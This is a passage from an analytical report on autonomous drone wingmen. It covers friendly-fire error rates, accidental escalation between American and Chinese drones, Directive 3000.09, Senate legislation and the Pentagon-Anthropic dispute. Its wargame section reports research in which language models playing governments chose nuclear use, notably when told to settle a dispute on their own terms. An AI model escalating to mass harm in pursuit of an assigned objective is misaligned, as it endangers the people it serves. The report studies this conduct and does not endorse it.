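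No public account suggests that software decided to fire in any of these recent cases. All of them happened during or soon after missile or drone attacks, when commanders would also be most tempted to let machines fire faster.

### When faster fire is worth the mistakes

The earlier tables of American and Chinese scores assumed a number of mistakes, but that number depends on the software's error rate and on how many friendly aircraft the drones meet. The numbers here are also invented. Suppose the drones meet 100 enemy aircraft and shoot down 10 more of them without per-shot approval than with it. They also meet friendly aircraft, and the error rate in the table is the share of these that the drones shoot down but a pilot would have spared.

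| Friendly share of all aircraft met | Friendly aircraft met | Net gain, error rate 1 in 1,000 | Net gain, error rate 1 in 100 | Net gain, error rate 1 in 20 | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | +9.9 | +9 | +5 | 1 in 10 |
| 80% | 400 | +9.6 | +6 | −10 | 1 in 40 |
| 95% | 1,900 | +8.1 | −9 | −85 | 1 in 190 |

The break-even rate is the number of extra kills divided by the number of friendly aircraft met. In the middle row, it is 10 ÷ 400, or 1 in 40. Software that wrongly shoots 1 friend in 100 is well worth using when half the traffic is friendly, but it does more harm than good when 95% is friendly.

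In Iraq in 2003, allied aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile that the Patriots engaged. If automatic firing had stopped only one extra missile in ten, it would have stopped about one more missile, while two allied aircraft were lost. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step, so all nine interceptions may have depended on the automatic mode, which would be a much better result for the same losses. In a war with China, allied aircraft would not outnumber enemy targets so heavily, because China would have many aircraft of its own in the air.

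Jamming increases both the gain from dropping human approval and the errors. Drones that need approval can't fire if they can't reach their pilot, so dropping the requirement might let them shoot down 50 more enemy aircraft instead of 10 more. The break-even error rates then rise fivefold, to 1 in 2, 1 in 8 and 1 in 38. But the drones have also lost their shared tracks and perhaps the IFF replies. If their error rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, dropping approval still produces a net gain of 30 aircraft when 80% of the traffic is friendly, but a net loss of 45 when 95% is. Whether a jammed link justifies autonomy therefore depends on the share of friendly aircraft nearby.

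The table treats all aircraft as equal. If losing a crewed friendly fighter is as bad as letting three enemy drones escape, the break-even rates become three times stricter. The table also leaves out airliners and the chance that a mistaken shot widens the war.

### The same mistake in every drone

Two air forces can have the same average error rate and run very different risks. Suppose 100 drones each meet one friendly aircraft in a day, and each has a 1% chance of shooting it down. On average they destroy one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they destroy five or more is about 0.3%. If the mistakes instead come from a flaw in their shared software that makes every drone fire on one day in a hundred, the average is still one aircraft a day, but they destroy all 100 on that day and none on the others.

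An ordinary equipment change could cause such a mistake. An ally might fit a new fuel tank to its fighters, and the altered radar echo might match an enemy type in the drones' software. A pilot who shoots down a friendly aircraft may hear about it on the radio within seconds, as will the other pilots, but drones with a jammed link wouldn't receive that warning.

People can share mistakes too, as when the Army trained Patriot crews in general to trust the system. Once engineers find a flaw in shared software, they can correct it in every drone, whereas the Army still hadn't fully fixed its Patriot training 14 years after the shootdowns. Using software from several companies, as the Air Force does, would limit the damage from a flaw, but only if the part that identifies targets differs between companies.

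An enemy can also search for a flaw and trigger it on purpose. Some drones will crash in enemy territory, and engineers there can study the wreckage. They might learn to block IFF replies just as friendly jets are coming home, or to fly a decoy near those jets that transmits a copy of an enemy radar signal. People fall for tricks too. According to Janes, Iranian pilots claimed that their raid had confused the Kuwaitis so badly that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es. Another pilot may not fall for the same trick, but one that fools a drone will probably work on every drone with the same software until someone changes it.

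Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June 2026, a week after a presidential memorandum ordered a quick update of Directive 3000.09 (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and how the Pentagon was balancing speed against the risk of enemy manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that adversaries would use such incidents to deprive the United States of access to allied bases and airspace. His other questions covered safeguards for civilians in host countries, staff to deal with civilian harm, and how regularly the Pentagon briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He requested answers by 26 June.

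The question about bases matters because one mistake could lead to the loss of far more than one aircraft. In a war with China, many American fighters would fly from Japan. If an American drone shot down a Japanese jet and Tokyo grounded every armed drone on its territory, the whole local drone fleet would be out of the war. An enemy would therefore have good reason to provoke such a mistake. Gallego's question about friendly fire also applies to AI systems that only recommend targets.

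### What tests would have to show

Kendall's reply, that people should "let the AI do it" once it decides better than they do, is hard to reject on grounds of friendly fire, because people made most of the mistakes described here. If software shot down fewer friendly aircraft than pilots do, requiring a pilot's approval would kill some of the air force's own crews. People who think machines should never decide to kill could still object for that reason.

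Good software could also reduce mistakes without replacing the pilot. If pilot and software each mistake a friend for an enemy 1 time in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1 time in 10,000. A warning that the contact was climbing might have saved Flight 655. However, their mistakes will be related if the pilot sees only the software's label. Requiring both to agree also takes longer and lets more enemies escape.

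Proving that software is better than a pilot takes many trials. By a standard statistical rule, if the software meets 3,000 friendly aircraft without shooting at any, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 190, the break-even rate in the bottom row of the table, takes about 570 trials without an error. At the pace of the X-62A's intercepts in April 2026, 3,000 trials would take almost 900 flights. Most of the trials would therefore have to be simulations, which are only as reliable as their imitation of radar echoes and jamming.

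Besides the mixed traffic and the comparison with pilots suggested earlier, the trials would need to include broken transponders, decoys and lost links, roughly as often as they would occur in a real war. A test with ten enemies and two friends would rarely reveal a fault that affects one in 500 friendly aircraft.

Peacetime tests have often fallen short of this. Before the *Vincennes* shootdown, according to Ding, government auditors found that Aegis crews in sea tests could predict roughly where and when threats would appear and what type they would be. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The failure was caused by a timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but hadn't made it a priority because they didn't expect crews to run the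 computer that long without a restart. When exercises did expose the weakness of Mode 4, nobody fixed it before the invasion of Iraq, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" by this.

Militaries also keep some of their radar and jamming techniques secret until a war starts, so testers can't include them in trials. Testers could partly make up for this by giving a team that plays the enemy full access to the software and asking it to make the software shoot down friendly aircraft.

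Hawley thinks operators should build trust in an automated weapon gradually, from experience, and separately for each kind of situation. A cautious air force might first let its drones fire on their own only at missiles and uncrewed aircraft, far from friendly traffic, and add crewed targets once the drones had a good record. But much of that record would have to come from the war itself, and if Kendall is right about speed, the air force might be losing aircraft while it waited.

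## Could fights between machines escalate by accident?

A drone that shoots the wrong aircraft during a war kills friends or bystanders, but in peacetime the same mistake could start a war. Escalation, a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict, can happen without anyone wanting it. A weapon may do something nobody ordered, or a government may act on purpose without realising how seriously the other side will take it. Drone wingmen could combine the two, because one drone's software might make an error that other drones would then respond to exactly as their commanders had ordered.

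### Eighteen seconds over the East China Sea

Suppose an F-22 pilot and a J-20 pilot, each with four drones, meet on a peacetime patrol. The two groups of drones are 20 km apart and flying towards each other at 300 m/s. Their missiles average 1 km/s, as in the earlier examples. Both air forces have told their drones never to attack first, but to return fire immediately without asking. This sounds reasonable, since most air forces let their crews defend themselves.

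| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A Chinese drone banks sharply and sunlight glints off its wing. An American drone's software classifies this as a missile launch. |
| 1 second | The American drone fires at the Chinese drone. |
| 3 seconds | The Chinese drones detect a real missile and fire one at each American drone. |
| 5 seconds | The other three American drones detect those missiles and fire too. |
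| 16 seconds | The first American missile hits. |
| 17 seconds | The Chinese missiles hit. |
| 18 seconds | The other American missiles hit. |

If every missile hits, all eight drones are destroyed. The F-22 pilot can't intervene, because she needs about 5 seconds to answer a single request, and within four seconds of launch each missile is close enough to its target to steer by its own radar. After that, nobody can call it back. Her headquarters might hear about the fight a minute or two later, and the two governments perhaps half an hour after that. The American recordings show a Chinese drone firing first, and the Chinese recordings show an American drone firing first, so each government can honestly believe that the other attacked.

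Only one of the eight missiles was fired by mistake. The other seven were aimed at aircraft whose side had just fired. Better American software would have prevented this fight, but not one that began with a Chinese drone's error.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, suggest that a glint of sunlight mistaken for a missile launch, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could trigger accidental escalation. They argue that nobody can test such an encounter beforehand. Neither air force would share its software with the other for a test. Requiring a second sensor to confirm a launch before the drone fires would make errors rarer, but it would also add the delay that letting the drone fire without human approval was meant to avoid.

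### The flash crash comparison

Paul Scharre compares this kind of chain reaction to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, American share prices fell sharply within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another faster than anyone could follow. Prices recovered most of the loss before the end of the day.

Two programs can produce a runaway result even if neither has a bug and each follows a rule that is sensible by itself, such as an order to return fire. Altmann and Sauer recount that in 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. If one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 27% more, the price rises by about a quarter each round, and a $100 book passes $20 million after 54 rounds.

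Markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Scharre warns in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent, so a "flash war" would be much worse than a flash crash. No regulator has authority over both the American and Chinese air forces. Market damage is also easier to undo than a missile strike. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

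In other ways an air fight is less likely than automated trading to escalate out of control. A trading program can buy and sell the same share thousands of times, but eight drones with four missiles each can fire only 32 missiles. An air fight also takes time to spread, because drones on patrol 300 km away need about 17 minutes to arrive at 300 m/s. Software might fight the first exchange alone, but people would have time to prevent a second if their links still worked and they knew what had happened.

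Scharre largely accepts this. In a 2018 talk, according to Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, he said that a flash war between physical machines was "probably not that plausible", because physics would slow it to speeds at which people could begin to react. He worried more about attacks on computer networks, which take milliseconds. His point applies better to how a fight spreads than to how it starts, since 18 seconds is too short for the pilot in the example to react. Even a skirmish of that size could bring two governments close to war.

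The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a proposal for military circuit breakers, which would automatically restrict AI-driven weapons once fighting passed a set intensity. An air force could, for instance, allow each group of drones one shot without approval and then make them turn away. In the example, the American group would have fired one missile instead of four, and three of the Chinese drones would have survived. But unlike a market's circuit breaker, which stops every trader at once, this one would stop only the side that installed it. An enemy who learned the limit could provoke the one permitted shot and then attack. That might mean losing four drones on a peacetime patrol, which a government could well accept, but an air force couldn't sustain such losses through a long war.

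### Reasons to shoot first

Fast weapons might also make a government more willing to attack on purpose. Altmann and Sauer think that autonomous swarms would make a surprise attack more attractive, because the attacker risks no crews, spends little, and can overwhelm the defence from many directions at once. They were thinking mostly of small disposable drones, like the 103 that the Pentagon flew as a swarm in 2016. Uncrewed jets that cost a third as much as a fighter fit that description less well, though an attacker using them would still risk fewer pilots.

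According to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, Michael Horowitz argued in the Journal of Strategic Studies article *When Speed Kills* that the speed of autonomous weapons could reward whoever strikes first, but that leaders might hold back because they don't know how reliably their own weapons will work or how the enemy's are programmed to respond. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his similar point that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

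Rough numbers help show how these effects oppose each other. Suppose a government scores peace at 100, a war in which it fires first at 40, and a war in which the enemy fires first at 10. If it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, waiting has an average score of 100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p*. Firing first is better only when that average falls below 40, which happens when *p* is above about 67%.

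| Situation | War after firing first | War after the enemy fires first | Firing first pays if the chance of an enemy attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fight | 40 | 10 | 67% |
| Faster weapons make the first shot worth more | 70 | 10 | 33% |
| Same, but leaders doubt their own weapons | 50 | 10 | 56% |
| Slow fight, but an enemy first strike would cut the links to the drones | 40 | −50 | 40% |

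The bottom row follows an argument by Jacquelyn Schneider, whose work Grauer reviews alongside Horowitz's. She thinks a force that depends on a central, vulnerable network gives both sides a reason to strike first, because the enemy can gain a lot by destroying the network and the owner knows it. An air force has this weakness if its drones can do nothing without a pilot's approval and its links are easy to cut.

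So autonomy could make a crisis calmer in one respect. If drones are authorized in advance to fire without a link, the enemy has less reason to attack the links, and the drones' owner can wait with less risk. An air force could get some of the same benefit by spreading the network over many relays, without giving the drones authority to fire. Requiring human approval for each shot doesn't guarantee restraint, because generals who expect their side to be slower once shooting starts may press for a deliberate human order to fire first.

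The worst outcome would be nuclear escalation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes the fear that a country might lose an air war so fast that it has no time to think about its nuclear weapons, and so might prepare to launch them sooner or let local commanders decide. He also gives the counterargument that nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war. In his view, the risk depends mostly on whether a country trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and he says the evidence doesn't yet support even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect.

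### What players did in wargames

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame in which players could decide how much autonomy to give their weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to show resolve.

That second finding is troubling because turning up the autonomy works as a threat by making an accident more likely, so players were raising the risk at the tensest moments. It may also be a poor signal, because the other side has to take the announcement on trust. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm things down. The researchers called their study exploratory, and one game can show that such a chain of events is possible but not how likely it is.

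In the newest games, AI models play the governments. Kenneth Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) later described three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, with language models on both sides. In the first two versions, the models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

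League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they can't be sure what caused the difference. The models were also making national policy rather than flying aircraft. But if the result holds up, the objective a machine is given may matter as much as the machine itself. A drone ordered to patrol and survive can leave when a Chinese drone comes close, while one ordered to keep Chinese aircraft out of an area has to stay and confront them.

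### When nobody is aboard

The best argument against this worry is that a government that loses a drone has no dead pilot to avenge. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through a crisis in which an adversary shot down one of their aircraft, which was crewed in some games and uncrewed in others. Players who lost a drone escalated less. A survey experiment and real cases supported the finding, which he calls "remote-controlled restraint".

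The best-known real case happened on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone worth more than $100 million near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile sites, then called them off at the last moment. He said the strikes might have killed about 150 people, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

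Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* recalls that in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American EP-3 spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, the EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, and China held its crew. In 2023 crewed Russian fighters forced an uncrewed American MQ-9 down into the Black Sea, and there was no crew to rescue or negotiate over. Neither collision led to fighting, so the 2001 case also shows that leaders can keep a deadly collision from escalating when they have time.

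In 2019, Trump had about a day between Iran's shootdown of an American drone and his decision on how to respond. If a second American drone had been nearby with orders to return fire, it might have killed the Iranian missile crew within minutes, before he knew about it. Iran's leaders would then have had to decide how to respond to deaths. Uncrewed aircraft calm a crisis only if their operators accept losing them rather than ordering them to fire back in self-defence.

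Governments may also take more risks with drones because they can accept losing them. Altmann and Sauer think uncrewed aircraft have already made leaders readier to use force, and they cite wargames that support this. If drones made incidents three times as common and each one half as likely to escalate, the total risk of escalation would rise by 50%. Drone wingmen also fly with crewed fighters, so a fight between drones could easily kill the pilots directing them.

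### Border incident or open war

Most alarms on a peacetime patrol would be false. Suppose American and Chinese drones meet 20 times a day, with four drones on each side, and each drone has a 1-in-100,000 chance of wrongly detecting an attack in each meeting. That gives 160 chances of a false alarm a day, or about 58,000 a year, so a false alarm comes roughly every 20 months. If a real surprise attack comes once in ten years, there would be about six false alarms for every real one.

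In an open war with 50 real attacks a day, the same software would give one false alarm for every 31,000 real attacks. Jamming and decoys would make errors more common, but even if they multiplied the error rate by 100, there would still be about 300 real attacks for each false alarm. A false alarm also does less damage in a war, because if a drone mistakenly detects a shot from an enemy fighter and shoots the fighter down, its commander wanted that fighter shot down anyway.

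The risk of waiting for a person's approval differs just as much between peace and war. In peacetime, holding fire over the East China Sea might lead to the loss of a few drones once in ten years. In a war, the same delay would occur dozens of times a day. Kendall's argument about speed is therefore strongest after a war has begun, and the case for a person's approval is strongest before then, when one shot could decide whether a war starts.

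A person can also use knowledge that isn't on the sensors. In 1983 Soviet early-warning computers indicated an incoming American nuclear attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. Horowitz writes that Petrov's trust in his own judgment may have prevented a nuclear war. An F-22 pilot on patrol would also know that nobody in the morning briefing expected an attack. But Petrov had minutes to think, while the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about one minute and made the wrong decision. Human approval is a good safeguard in a border incident only if the aircraft are far enough apart to leave time for it.

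Drones could also escalate a war by accident after it has begun. In a limited war over Taiwan, a drone that followed an enemy fighter over the Chinese mainland, or shot down a radar plane that also watches for nuclear attack, could widen the war as badly as a first shot in peacetime. In *Army of None*, a review of Scharre's book, Klare (2018) stresses that machines wouldn't know when to slow the fighting so that negotiators could talk. Commanders could reduce some of these risks by keeping drones out of certain areas and off certain targets, while letting them fire freely elsewhere.

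### Who should switch it on

The US Navy already handles Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles and can fire by itself, differently in peacetime and wartime. Scharre told the Carnegie Council audience that crews don't keep it fully automatic in peacetime. The Air Force could do the same with drone wingmen by loading a peacetime setting before every flight and allowing the wartime one only on an order from the president or the defence secretary. Directive 3000.09 wouldn't impose this limit by itself, because its senior review covers whether the military may develop and field a weapon. The limit would have to come from the rules of engagement.

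In a surprise attack, that order might come late. The losses would fall mainly on the drones already in the air, perhaps a few dozen, because drones still on the ground could take off with the new setting. Drones that had lost their links couldn't receive the order, so they would have to fly home or defend themselves within their old limits.

If the authority took effect without an order, as soon as software decided that hostilities had started, the software could mistake a glint of sunlight for an attack and start the fighting itself. A president could instead authorize a regional commander in advance to make that decision, on a condition that people can check, such as missiles landing on an American base. This is faster than waiting for Washington, and it still requires a person to confirm that the attack is real.

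A rule could let drones shoot down incoming missiles at all times. If the American drone in the example had been allowed to fire only at missiles, it would have launched an interceptor at a glint and hit nothing. The Chinese drones might still have mistaken the interceptor for an attack, so the rule works much better if both sides follow it.

Distance also helps. If the drones had stayed 60 km apart, a missile would have taken 46 seconds to arrive instead of about 15, giving a pilot enough time to check whether a suspected launch was real. But keeping that far apart takes cooperation, and pilots who want to intimidate the other side fly close on purpose.

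The United States could adopt some of these rules alone. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about a South China Sea crisis set around 2030, in which both sides had many uncrewed aircraft and vessels. The expert players concluded that Washington should follow safety rules for its drones even if China refused to. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, told Breaking Defense that the United States would probably program its drones that way anyway, and that doing so would at least keep it from adding to the confusion. This is expert judgment rather than a measured result, but the advice suits peacetime, when programming drones to be cautious has little downside.

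Horowitz proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" with China, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the two sides would share information about how they deploy such weapons. The understanding between Trump and Xi also fits accidental escalation better than a war already under way, because a first shot between nuclear powers is a major action by any definition.

Altmann and Sauer want a full ban, though they share Kendall's doubts about inspecting software. They propose putting a "glass box" in every weapon to keep a secure record of what its sensors detected and what its operators ordered. A government would have to hand over this record in encrypted form if others suspected a violation. The record is meant for checking a treaty, but it could also help after a fight like the one over the East China Sea by showing that the American drone had fired at a reflection and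 that no one had ordered an attack. Beijing might suspect a forgery, so the record would be more convincing if both air forces had agreed beforehand on how to make it and who would keep it.

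## Are humans being taken out of these decisions already?

Kendall told Lipton in November 2023 that machines would eventually need the power to take lethal action on their own. He gave no date, so the three years since then can't refute him, but in that time the Air Force's drone wingmen have changed far more than the rules for using them. By early December 2026, two of the aircraft had fired missiles and one had taken orders from a fighter in flight. The Air Force was still promising that a person would decide on every weapon they release. The Pentagon was three months late with a new version of Directive 3000.09, and a Senate committee had voted to write much of the old version into law.

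### Who ordered the missile shots

In July 2026 a prototype of Anduril's Fury took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and launched an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", an aircraft that existed only as data. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) describes the missile as inert, which presumably means it had no explosive warhead.

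Mark Shushnar, Anduril's vice president of autonomous airpower, gave the fullest account of who did what. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's Lattice software received a track of the target, an operator told the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". So a person chose the one target, as the Air Force's rule requires. The drone apparently didn't have to find or identify the target, because its software was given the track.

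Shushnar also called the strike "beyond-line-of-sight" without explaining the phrase. If he meant that the operator's order went through a satellite or relay, it used a link that is usually easier to jam than a short one from a nearby fighter. Neither he nor the Air Force described any jamming.

In the October flight, which tested the short link, an F-22 pilot directed a Fury from the cockpit. D'Urso notes that crewed fighters had flown beside both prototypes during the summer but hadn't controlled them. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the drone's software interpreted the pilot's directives and carried out manoeuvres and "simulated combat tasks". It isn't clear whether those tasks included a simulated missile shot. The pilot directed only one drone, so the flight is also weak evidence about how a pilot would cope with eight.

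The other design, General Atomics' Vengeance, fired its first missile in November. In *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, D'Urso (2026) reports that it launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay at another digital target over the Navy's China Lake range in California. The Fury has no internal bay and carries its missiles under its wings, which makes it easier to see on radar.

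Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes an Air Force statement saying earlier flights had checked that the drone carried out "operator commands" precisely. He doesn't report who authorized the November shot or where that person was. The Air Force's policy implies that a human operator authorized the shot, but this hasn't been published.

As publicly described, none of these tests had a fighter pilot in the air ordering a drone to fire a real missile, which is the situation the Air Force's promise covers. Australia went further in one respect in December 2025, when its air force used a Boeing-built MQ-28 drone to hit a real fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120 missile.

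The U.S. Air Force statement from July describes the human operator as someone "who maintains command and control of the platform at all times", which is impossible while jamming has cut the link. But the statement also reserves the decision to release a weapon "exclusively" for the operator. Under a strict reading, a drone wingman with no link may not pick a new target, though it could perhaps finish an attack that the pilot had already ordered.

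The promise could also weaken without anyone withdrawing it if pilots give drones broader orders. An order such as "clear that area of enemy fighters" would leave the choice of targets to the drone, yet a spokesperson could still say that a human had decided to use force. The "high-level" directives used in the October test are a convenient way to control a drone, but they could also let the Air Force give up per-shot approval without announcing it.

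The budget is ambiguous evidence. For fiscal year 2027, the Air Force asked for roughly $1.4 billion to develop the drones and nearly $1 billion to buy them. If each drone cost a third of the price of an F-35A, which averages about $83 million, the purchase money would buy about 35 aircraft if all of it went to airframes. If the Air Force agreed with Kendall's 2023 line about losing, it would have little reason to buy drones that need a person's approval unless it meant to drop the requirement later. Lipton's report that generals expected to require approval "at least at first" would fit that plan. But the Air Force may think the drones are worth having with or without the requirement.

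### A directive three months overdue

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews afterward to keep up with what AI can do. The deadline fell on 3 September, but in early December there was still no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the update. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, and it is unknown what the update will say about human judgment or lost communications.

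The Pentagon could change a great deal in the new version and still keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," which will get the most attention. It could exempt more weapons from senior review, or require approval from one official instead of three. It could also relax the limits on time and area, which would matter most under jamming.

Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the last revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). That was fair overall, but the revision removed the 2012 rule on what drones must do when they lose contact with their operators.

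Yearly reviews may matter more than the first rewrite. The Pentagon went about a decade without a major revision of the original directive. On the new schedule, it could revise the rules three or four times before the drone wingmen enter service around the end of the decade. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that any policy on this technology will be outdated within six months. He also said the discussion has to include what adversaries are doing, because the United States will have to respond. Of the remarks officials and legislators made about the revision, this comes closest to Kendall's argument.

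In June, however, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This misstates the directive, which has a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets.

So the official line in 2026 was stricter than the written policy, and close to the opposite of what Kendall had said in office. A more charitable reading is that "in the loop" covers the commander who sends the drone out. The official was right on that reading, but the assurance means much less, because it would remain true even if no one approved any individual shot.

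### What the Senate committee wants

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. According to Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it also lists features that the weapons must have, and several of them depend on a radio link.

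| Requirement in the Senate draft | What it means for a drone wingman with a jammed link |
|---|---|
| People exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Nothing new, because a commander can do this before the flight |
| Human operators can supervise the weapon | The drone has a radio for this, but it isn't working |
| Someone can intervene or stop the weapon | An order to stop may not arrive, though a permission with a time limit still expires |
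| A fail-safe allows manual control | Nobody can take control until the link returns |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | The data stops or shrinks to a few short messages |
| The weapon keeps records of its target data and logic | The drone can store them and hand them over later |

Whether the draft would forbid a jammed drone from attacking under prior authorization depends on whether lawyers read the rules in the middle rows as being about design or use. The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon raises the same question. If the rules are about use, the Air Force couldn't plan for a drone to choose targets when nobody can reach it, and Petraeus and Flanagan would have good reason to object. Liang's description of the draft fits the design reading somewhat better, since most of the rules concern what the weapon must include. But the draft also says that the weapons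 must be "designed and employed" so that people can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, aims to ensure "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that it would effectively override Trump's memorandum by stopping the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

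It would probably do less than that, because a commander who authorizes attacks in advance can be fully responsible for them without approving individual shots. Kendall could support the phrase himself, since he wants people to be legally liable for these weapons.

The draft would have a more definite effect on the Pentagon's review process. It would put the senior reviews into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them by rewriting its own directive. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help because nobody has published an error rate for these drones.

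The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite his amendment, because of its $1.15 trillion cost and because Trump had gone to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. The House committee's version is much less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive to address many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law. The bill was still before Congress at the start of December, and it is unclear what happened to the rules after June.

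Congress had already passed a smaller measure in the previous year's defence act. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The section is titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". It also extends an earlier law on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews. Notification should make a wartime waiver of the senior review harder to hide from Congress, though it wouldn't let Congress veto one.

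### What officials mean by speed

Officials often talked about speed in 2026, but they mostly meant how quickly the military buys and fields technology. Trump's memorandum tells the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. After the F-22 flight in October, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink praised the "unprecedented speed" at which the service and industry were delivering new capability. Kendall's argument is about the seconds a pilot takes to approve a shot. An air force could halve the time it takes to buy a drone and still have a pilot approve every shot.

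The new Autonomous Warfare Command has a similar purpose and is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots in all the services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and aims to establish it by 1 October 2027 under a four-star commander. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes him as saying that Ukraine's lesson is the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt". Petraeus and Flanagan instead concluded from the same war that the side waiting for human approval loses.

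Hegseth named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in heavy armour. He was comparing cheap new weapons with expensive old ones, but the comparison has no bearing on who decides when to shoot.

A 30 November memo gives the command's approved mission, which includes building affordable uncrewed forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", meaning making the enemy spend more on defending than the United States spends on attacking. The mission does not cover approval of individual shots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and to choose a commander by 7 January. A new unified command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can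 delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The command could still affect the firing rule later. Hegseth wants new career paths for "autonomous warfighters", and an organisation staffed by them, with its own four-star general, would probably argue for fewer limits on autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was more closely related to the question of who fires. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

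Liang describes the dispute as being about whether a supplier may forbid uses that the law allows. That account doesn't include the claim that people are too slow to approve each shot, so the dispute is poor evidence that the Pentagon had adopted Kendall's reasoning. It does show that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option open and was willing to punish a company for closing it.

Anthropic's refusal also left open the possibility that machines could one day decide to kill. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run them. Kendall set a similar condition at the Mitchell Institute in July, that people must be confident in the machine before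 they let it decide, though he and Amodei might well disagree about when that condition is met.

The dispute has little direct connection to drone wingmen. The Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon. Other companies supply the software that flies the drone wingmen.

### Faster decisions by people

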